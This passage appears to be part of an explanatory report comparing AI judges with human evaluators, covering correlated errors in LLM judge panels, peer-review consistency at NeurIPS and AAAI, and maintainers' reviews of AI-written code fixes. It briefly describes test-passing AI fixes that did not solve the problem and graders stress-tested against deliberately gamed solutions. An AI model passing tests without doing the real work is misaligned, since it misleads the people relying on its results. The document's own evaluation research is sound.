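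The 22-point shortfall on MNLI still overstates how badly the panel did, because people couldn't reach 94% either. Nie and colleagues had a second crowd of 100 people label 200 of the MNLI items, and its majority label matched the first crowd's on only 86%. When a crowd splits 51 to 49, even a perfect reader can't know which label won. The simulated independent judges could do better than the second crowd because their error rates came from the same noisy labels and their mistakes cancelled out, but the ambiguity of a real sentence doesn't cancel out. If 86% is the realistic limit, the panel's shortfall is about 14 points. On SNLI and AlphaNLI the second crowd did slightly better than the simulation, so this objection doesn't apply there.

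### Whether models from different makers help

Choosing judges from different companies did not increase the nine-judge panel's effective votes, which fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each company. Pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.389, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two from Meta. But the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603.

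This comparison has only two same-maker pairs, so it is weak evidence. Li, Yu and Li (2026) made a better comparison in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, drawing thousands of nine-judge panels from 32 models by ten makers. Panels with at most one model per maker were about 2% more diverse than random panels on SNLI and AlphaNLI, and no more diverse on MNLI. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of different models did worse than they would if the models were independent. Mixing makers is easy and probably does no harm, but the judges remain far from independent.

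Correlated judges can still be useful when the items are clear. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a panel at Amazon to check facts about products. Given a listing for a laptop stand with a silver finish, the judges should mark the colour "silver" as correct, "black" as incorrect, and a weight that the listing never mentions as unknown. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so they gave only about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's nine judges did. Yet an expert checked 100 of the panel's unanimous verdicts and found none wrong. A true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result by luck, but a rate of 9% almost certainly couldn't.

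The items probably explain the difference. The type of question can't, because the three choices in this task are nearly the same as entailment, contradiction and neutral. A listing usually either states a colour or doesn't, whereas the MNLI pairs were included because people had disagreed about them. So the 9.1% error rate is a warning about contested material and shouldn't be applied to clear-cut checks.

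Scarinci and colleagues also report that the panel outperformed each of its members. This finding is weaker than the audit because the reference labels partly depended on the panel. When the panel's majority matched the label a program had originally assigned, as it did for 89% of products, the team accepted that label without human review. Using different models did help in this study. Three judges using different models, with one prompt each, reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for three judges using the same model with different prompts.

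### How independent the people were

Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This is the most direct statistical evidence here that people bring an independence that models lack, but it is much less reliable than the figure for the models.

The human estimate comes from a simulated panel. For each item, Kohli took the pooled counts, such as 60 entailment and 40 neutral, and drew ten labels at random in those proportions. The ten simulated people therefore label each item independently, and their errors correlate only because some items divide the crowd more than others. On MNLI, 5.8 votes from ten people implies a correlation of about 0.08, close to the 0.06 that remained among the models after the shuffle had removed every source of correlation except item difficulty. The human estimate thus leaves out the kind of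 shared error that the model estimate was designed to find.

If two fifths of the annotators always read strictly and choose neutral on doubtful pairs, while the rest choose entailment, any two strict readers will make the same mistakes. But the pooled counts don't record who gave which label, so this crowd looks exactly like one in which each person wavers independently. The difference may matter little for a panel picked at random from the whole crowd, because a weak or negative correlation between the groups offsets the strong correlation within each. It would matter a great deal for a panel recruited from one profession or one training course, as panels of expert reviewers often are.

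The choice of reference label also favours people. The label counted as correct is the majority label among the same 100 labels from which the imaginary people are drawn. If most of the crowd misreads a sentence, the misreading counts as correct, and models that read the sentence another way are all marked wrong on the same item. Part of the correlation between the models' errors may therefore reflect a difference in convention between people and models.

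One reason to expect such a difference is that the workers got definitions, an example and corrections during practice, while the models got only the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Kohli chose these terms because they appear in older test sets that the models were trained on. But those sets also carry the official labels that the new crowd often overturned. If the models learned the old labels, they would all get the overturned items wrong. This would be easy to check by comparing the models' wrong answers with the old labels.

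Convention can't explain everything, though. On 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answer doesn't depend on a close vote among 100 people, they were worth 1.99. There is good evidence that models from different companies share many real mistakes, but only weak evidence that people share fewer. A fair test would track individual people across items and score them against answers that came from outside their own group.

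### Thirty-two judges compared with the whole crowd

Kohli's panel included some old models, and scoring each verdict as right or wrong discards the disagreement that ChaosNLI was built to record. Li, Yu and Li's study addresses both problems. Its 32 judges include much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, so using newer models and more of them did not raise the total.

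The newer judges also matched the majority human label on MNLI no more often than the older ones, averaging 66.0% compared with 67.5% for Kohli's nine. The newer models are far better than GPT-4o at almost everything else, which makes it more likely that many of their "errors" on MNLI are different readings of the sentences rather than failures to understand them.

Instead of asking only whether the panel picked the most popular label, the researchers asked how closely its votes reproduced the crowd's full split. If people divide 60–30–10 among three labels, an ideal panel would divide the same way. The error is the squared distance between the panel's proportions and the crowd's, averaged over all items. On MNLI, a single person drawn at random from the crowd has an expected error of about 0.454. Averaging the labels of m such people divides this by m, which gives 0.227 for two people and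 0.151 for three. The 32 judges had an error of 0.197, so they were worth

0.454 / 0.197 = 2.30 people

The panel was worth 3.75 people on SNLI and 3.45 on AlphaNLI. The researchers estimate that adding similar models without limit would raise the SNLI figure only to 3.99, the AlphaNLI figure to 3.66 and the earlier figure to 2.39. Another panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 people on a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

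The study also reports a second, higher set of figures: 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50 people. These measure diversity, meaning the number of distinct ways in which the judges depart from the crowd. The two sets differ because departures can be varied without cancelling out. For example, two panels of four judges might label items on which people split evenly between two labels. In the first panel, the first two judges always agree with each other, and so do the last two, but the two pairs are unrelated. In the second, the second judge always contradicts the first, and the fourth always contradicts the third. Both panels have the same diversity score, because the score doesn't depend on whether two judges move together or in opposite directions. But the second panel splits evenly on every item, as people do, so its error is zero, while the first panel's error is 0.25.

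The lower figures are therefore the better guide for anyone who wants to replace human labels. An AI panel as diverse as 6.5 people may still estimate the crowd's opinion no better than three or four people would. Even the lower figures use the crowd's labels as the standard, so they measure how well models predict those labels, not how well either group understands the sentences.

Choosing members carefully improved the panels more than adding members did. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate models on each of four data sets, then tried every way of replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, some replacement increased diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy. The changed panels also reproduced the split in the crowd's labels better, by the equivalent of 11% to 33% more people.

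On MNLI, for example, three of the top five judges were Kimi models from the same company, Moonshot. The best swap for diversity replaced one of these and a Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked only 18th and 24th for accuracy. These weaker judges improved the panel because they had different faults, raising its accuracy from 73.25% to 74.05% and its diversity by 28%.

The accuracy gains may not hold up on new items. They ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the researchers picked each panel from thousands of candidates, then scored it on the same items they had used to pick it. With that many candidates, some would come out slightly ahead by luck. The diversity gains are much larger and more likely to hold up, but they also need testing on new items.

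### Judges that share the mistakes they are marking

Correlated errors also matter when there is only one judge, because the judge may share mistakes with the model it is marking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. That baseline is a little low, because a tempting wrong answer would also attract independent test-takers. More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same maker.

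Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model might get 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80. Both models get 15 of the remaining 20 questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those. The judge marks those nine as correct, so the weaker model scores 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60.

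A stronger model might get 90 right, including 75 of the judge's 80 and 15 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those 15 as wrong. Both are wrong on the other five of the 20, but they give the same answer on three, which the judge marks as right. The stronger model therefore scores 75 + 3 = 78. The judge's scores put the two models 14 points apart, when the true gap is 30.

The real results followed this pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same maker, and underrated more accurate ones. The effect resembles self-preference, but it doesn't depend on judges recognising a familiar style, because they marked only by comparing answers. Choosing a better judge does little to fix it if the models under test are better still. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known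 answers, which requires some of the human work that the AI judge was meant to save.

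## Scores and decisions in peer review

In peer review, researchers read another team's paper, criticise it and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. At the big AI conferences, three or four reviewers usually score each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. These committees are made up of real experts, unlike the simulated crowd used for Kohli's estimate of human independence. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how often two committees agree.

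### Two committees for the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as conference chairs in 2014. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and had both independently judge the same subset of papers, about a tenth of the submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger version from 2021. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, who didn't know that another copy existed.

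| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed on about a third fewer, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.35. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.3% expected if the choices were random. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the results had hardly changed.

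The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. However, some authors replied to reviewers only on the copy with the better scores, which may have increased the disagreement.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could easily go the other way, and counting those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. When chairs of disputed papers later read the other committee's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. But some disagreements came from errors rather than differences of opinion, because one committee had missed an incorrect proof or a closely related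 earlier paper that the other had found.

The committees agreed least about which papers deserved a talk or a special mention. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of quality that all reviewers recognise (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers therefore removes little of the disagreement. About half of the variation in the corrected scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

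The true share may be higher than half. With these variances, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to about 0.29 between two single reviewers. More recent figures are lower. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 in a sample from ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.18 at ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference.

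Even perfect agreement between committees wouldn't prove that they chose the right papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would agree every time. The pair therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The evidence about good papers is weaker, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see.

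### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a general AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the conference added an AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer.

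The system ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. A program first converted each paper into plain text, because GPT-5 misread some equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then examined five aspects of the paper in turn:

- the story, meaning the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports them
- the clarity of the presentation
- the experiments, with the option of running code
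- the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, again with code
- the significance of the work, with a web search for related publications

GPT-5 next drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the revised reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

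To test the system, the team used a model to plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. Elaborate prompting therefore helped here, although it had not helped with the shorter answers that Dev and colleagues tested. The system found 76.4% of the errors in correctness but only 44.8% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53.3%, so the final write-up left some of them out. No human reviewers took the same test, and the team used a model to check whether each review had identified the error.

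The conference also surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated individual reviews on nine criteria from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

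Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% said the AI review included concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it left out points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These responses are opinions from people who chose to take part. Each of the 5,834 responses concerns one review, so there may be fewer respondents than responses. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, so the pooled averages partly compare different groups. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. Everyone could see which review came from AI, and labels can affect ratings, as they did in Morabito and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

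The written comments are consistent with the test of planted errors. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who studies AI reviewing, similarly considers AI strongest on errors that anyone can check, such as a number that differs between a table and the text, and weaker on how new or important the research is. Human reviewers also disagree most easily about novelty and importance, so a complaint about an AI review's judgement of significance may sometimes be another difference of opinion.

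### How the scores differ

The AAAI reviews had no scores, so the evidence on scoring comes from studies in which models reviewed papers outside the official process. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) used 300 papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. Three models each reviewed every paper once and scored it from 0 to 10 in steps of two.

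| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but unlike the human scores, theirs did not distinguish posters from talks. They also used a narrower range than people and never gave a 0 or a 10. Gemini was the most lenient, with a median score for rejected papers of 6, which on ICLR's scale means just good enough to accept.

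The models' failure to separate posters from talks isn't strong evidence against them, because two human committees at NeurIPS could hardly agree on their top papers either. The comparison also favours people, because the average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than one model's score and can fall between the permitted values.

The test may have been too easy for the models in another respect. The researchers had to remove the conference's decision from the PDFs, so the accepted papers were presumably final versions that their authors had already improved in response to reviews. The sample may also be smaller than described, because the published test statistics fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers rather than the stated 200 and 100.

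The written criticisms suggest that people and models have different priorities. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses into 14 themes, and people and models shared several of the main ones. But the models more often complained about missing baselines, the existing methods that a new method should beat, while people more often raised how much computing a method needs. Human reviewers may bring this concern from their own work, where they might want to use the method, though the study doesn't test this.

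In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 ICLR submissions in the versions reviewers had seen, rather than later revisions. Human scores averaged 4.3, compared with 6.8 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for each of two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while the open models' scores had almost none. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, but the open models gave the two groups nearly the same scores.

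GPT-5's scores vary much less than human reviewers' scores, with a standard deviation of 1.0 compared with 1.9, but much of the human variation comes from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper. When Fichtl and colleagues averaged the human scores for each paper, the standard deviation among rejected papers was 1.12, close to GPT-5's 1.09. Among accepted papers it was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5. A narrower spread of scores can therefore result from less noise or from less ability to tell papers apart.

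Fichtl and colleagues also checked how many of the human reviewers' concerns appeared in the AI reviews. GPT-5 covered 46% of the essential concerns and 12% of the minor ones. It covered more than a typical human reviewer did, mainly because it wrote 3,447 words per review, while human reviewers wrote 454. With the same number of criticisms from each, GPT-5 and people did about equally well.

The results also depend on the prompt. Hatzel and colleagues tested six models with five prompts on 984 papers. The correlation between Llama 3.3's scores and human scores averaged 0.18 across the prompts and reached 0.29 with the best one. Both figures overstate the agreement, because the researchers compared each model's score with the closest human score. On average across the prompts, every model's scores were further from the human average than a constant guess of 2.5 on the five-point scale.

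### Paid experts in social science

GPT-5 Pro did better in a comparison with economists and social scientists. For *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) worked with The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research papers and publishes the results. They gave the model the experts' guidelines and had it rate 45 papers from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. Its overall ratings averaged 80.6, compared with 74.2 for the experts.

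When experts rated a paper very high or very low, the model's rating was usually more moderate. Klotzbücher and colleagues suggest this is because developers' training discourages extreme answers, but they didn't test this explanation. Some of the effect would appear with any second evaluator. A paper with a very low rating has probably had an unusually harsh reader as well as real faults, so the next person's rating will tend to be closer to average.

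Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This is true of how they ranked the papers, where the correlation was 0.44 between the model and an expert, after adjusting for the lower noise of averaged ratings, and 0.43 between two experts. But the ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme ratings, was only 0.34 between the model and an expert, compared with 0.57 between two experts. GPT-5 Pro may therefore be a reasonable extra rater for most papers but a poor choice for finding exceptional ones. These figures are uncertain because the study covered only 45 papers, and the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

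Agreement also varied by criterion. On open science, which includes sharing data, two experts' ratings had a correlation of about zero. The model's ratings were 17 points lower than the experts' on this criterion but higher on every other one.

### How similar AI reviews are

A second review is useful if it raises something new. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews do this less than human ones. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. Two reviews that are alike in both have a similarity closer to 1.

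The analysis covered all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detection program had labelled 21% of them as entirely AI-written, although human reviewers had submitted them. Reviews of different papers were slightly more similar to each other among those labelled AI-written (an average similarity of 0.486) than among the rest (0.467).

The difference was much larger when the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers themselves. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. For reviews of different papers, the average was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for people. When the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, the gap for reviews of the same paper widened, with 0.835 for AI and 0.658 for humans, so standard summaries and praise don't explain the results.

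The single prompt probably explains some of the similar wording. Both models followed the same detailed instructions and wrote about three times as much as people did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase of that length appeared in more than 0.8% of the AI-written reviews that people had submitted to ICLR. Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar criticism.

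The scores are more informative about shared judgement. On the 60 papers, the correlation was 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude, 0.14 between two human reviewers, and 0.15 between a model and a person. A model's scores therefore matched a person's about as well as another person's did, though Baumann and colleagues describe the 0.15 correlation as weak.

Less noisy scores might explain part of the two models' closer agreement, but the models also seem to share preferences that human reviewers don't. If models and people were measuring the same quality and differed only in noise, the correlation between a model and a person should be about √(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26, but it was 0.15. If the models do share preferences, a second AI review adds less information than its low noise would suggest, as with the panels of AI judges. The sample is small, though, and GPT-5.1 on its own did reach 0.26.

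### Whether predicting acceptance is a fair test

Baumann and colleagues also argue that human scores are better because they predict ICLR's decisions more accurately. They measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect predictor.

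| ICLR 2026 papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI review (8,015 papers) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each (1,850 papers) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human averages were less noisy. Requiring at least two reviews of each kind per paper reduces this advantage and shrinks the gap from 0.112 to 0.047.

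The "AI scores" come from reviews that people submitted and a program identified as AI-written. Nobody knows whether the model or the person chose the score. A reviewer who has a chatbot write the review may also have read the paper less carefully than one who doesn't.

A more basic problem is that ICLR's area chairs read these scores before making their decisions. Human scores would predict acceptance well even if they had nothing to do with quality, because they influenced the chairs' decisions. Scores from AI-written reviews influenced decisions too, but a chair who suspected that a chatbot had written a review might have given it less weight. Its score would then predict the decision less well, however accurate it was. We would also expect the high AUC for all scores together if chairs used all the reviews.

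The bias is stronger in the studies by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez and by Fichtl and colleagues, because the chairs saw the human scores but not the models'. A fairer comparison would be with human reviewers whose opinions the chairs hadn't seen either. The NeurIPS experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. When one committee's verdicts in 2021 are used to predict the other's, the AUC is only about 0.67. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.710 for AI scores, because average scores carry more information than a yes or no. But it shows that even a full committee of experts does poorly at predicting a decision it had no part in.

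How well a model predicts acceptance is therefore a reasonable test of whether it could imitate a conference's decisions, but a poor test of whether its judgement is worse than a person's. Facts that don't depend on the original scores, such as errors that researchers later confirm, would be better evidence.

### The case against automating peer review

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems shouldn't write paper reviews. They argue mainly that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out, while a single model would have the same biases on every paper. They also report that rewriting a paper can raise its AI score without improving the science.

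The NeurIPS results show that half the accepted papers would change with a new committee, so little of the random error cancels out among three or four reviewers. But when mistakes are random, a good paper that one committee rejects can still succeed elsewhere. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. If every venue used the same model, a good paper might fail each time for the same reason. Cortes and Lawrence similarly warn that consistent errors could shut out a particular type of paper.

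This argument is stronger against replacing human reviewers than against a system like AAAI's, which adds an AI review without a score to the human ones. The risk there is that human reviewers adopt the model's criticisms as their own and lose some of their independence. Few AAAI respondents said the AI review had changed their view, but people don't always notice what has influenced them.

Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with tasks that people can quickly check, such as finding invented references, and want conferences to test anything more ambitious before using it. Current rules vary widely. When Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 111 venues in May 2026, 58% of the medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI, compared with 21% of the AI conferences.

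NeurIPS designed such a test for 2026. The test randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot they can use freely, or with a more structured assistant. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them. Random assignment prevents careless reviewers from skewing the comparison by choosing AI more often, but the area chairs' opinions are again the standard.

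## Software maintainers and automatic graders judging the same code

Anyone can run code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a research paper. Programmers automate this check with tests, short programs that give the code an input and compare its output with the correct one. Tests usually measure what the code does, not how well it is written. They are automatic graders but contain no language model, so comparing them with people can't show how AI judges differ from people. The comparison can still show what experts look for beyond the correctness that tests can check.

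In open-source projects, whose code is public, programmers called maintainers review proposed changes and either merge them into the project's code or ask for improvements. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI-written changes much as they would review any other contribution.

### What the tests missed

The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which counts as a success if it passes the tests. METR took fixes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 problems in three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human ones, and METR didn't tell them which were which.

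The main results come from AI fixes that had passed the tests, and the counts for each model add up to 265 of these. The other 31 appear to be fixes that had failed, which METR used to check whether good work was failing the tests.

After adjusting for human inconsistency, the models' average success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did. Without that adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the fixes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, assuming they rejected every fix that failed the tests.

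Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes were poor code, perhaps because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. Only the complaints about code quality concern priorities. A fix that breaks other code or leaves the problem unsolved is wrong by anyone's standard, so the maintainers were also finding errors that the tests had missed. Some of these may have been false alarms, because the maintainers had no test tools and judged the code by reading it.

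Fixes fell short for different reasons from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing fixes that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer fixes that failed the tests and more whose only fault was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Claude models, but its code was substantially worse than the Claude models' code by this standard. Writing working code and writing code that a maintainer wants to keep therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

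The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect the project's standards or one person's strictness. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the fixes between them, so the study did not directly measure how often two maintainers disagree.

### The human baseline

METR estimated the noise in the maintainers' decisions from the 47 human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, an inconsistency like that of the NeurIPS committees, which rejected half of each other's accepted papers. Most of the rejected fixes were close to acceptable, though, as maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge.

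METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, the adjusted rate is

34% / 68% = 50%

This is sound as a comparison, because it means that maintainers accepted the model's fixes half as often as human ones. It would show that half the model's fixes are good only if every rejected human fix was good and maintainers never accepted a bad fix.

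Suppose 100 fixes pass the tests and half of them are good. Maintainers who accept 68% of good fixes and 10% of bad ones will accept 34 + 5 = 39. Dividing 39 by 0.68 gives 57 good fixes, which is seven too many. The usual correction, which Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applies to AI judges of code, first subtracts the rate at which evaluators accept bad work:

(39% − 10%) / (68% − 10%) = 50%

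The example is close to METR's data, in which maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The 10% figure is invented, because METR didn't measure how often maintainers accept bad fixes. The true rate may be lower, since maintainers accepted a test-failing fix for only one of 27 problems.

The other assumption, that the 32% of human fixes were rejected only because of noise, is also doubtful. Some of those fixes may have had real faults, or the projects' standards may have risen since the fixes were merged. In either case, dividing by 68% makes the AI fixes look too good. The acceptance rate for human fixes also may not apply to AI fixes. When Li used AI judges' error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct their verdicts on the next version, the average error in comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

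The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, so its estimate of 24.2 points is less certain than reported, though the existence of a gap isn't in doubt.

METR also tried a looser standard, which counts a fix as a success if maintainers consider it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the gap comes from fixes that needed only a little more work, which a model might well have finished if it could respond to a review.

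Each model made a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the human fixes in the study were the final versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. However, some conditions favoured the models: METR removed leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger pieces of work. The models are also more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

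### Writing maintainers' standards into a grader

If tests miss much of what maintainers care about, one solution is to have them write it down. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did this for its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and wrote criteria for judging the solutions, spending over 40 hours on each task.

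Each maintainer divided the criteria into blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and less important quality criteria. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and other programs check whether it changes only what it should. If the agent wrote tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. An AI judge handles only what is hard to check mechanically, such as readability and whether the code suits the project's design.

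In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the screen's error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, even though a test of the program's output would not catch it.

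To check the criteria, each author tried to get a passing score with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then wrote a good solution that differed from the official one, to make sure the grader would accept it, and four more solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

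These checks show that authors tried hard to make the grader follow their standards, but not how often it agrees with a maintainer who reviews new code without seeing the criteria. Lu and colleagues give no figure for that. Their main accuracy claim is also unclear. In one place they report that 81% fewer bad solutions were accepted than on a rival benchmark, and in another that there were 81% fewer errors of any kind than on other leading benchmarks.

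FrontierCode also seems stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the official solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found faults in that code. METR's maintainers likewise rejected a third of the merged fixes they saw. A low score on FrontierCode therefore means that a solution fell short of a carefully written standard that some merged human code would presumably fail too.

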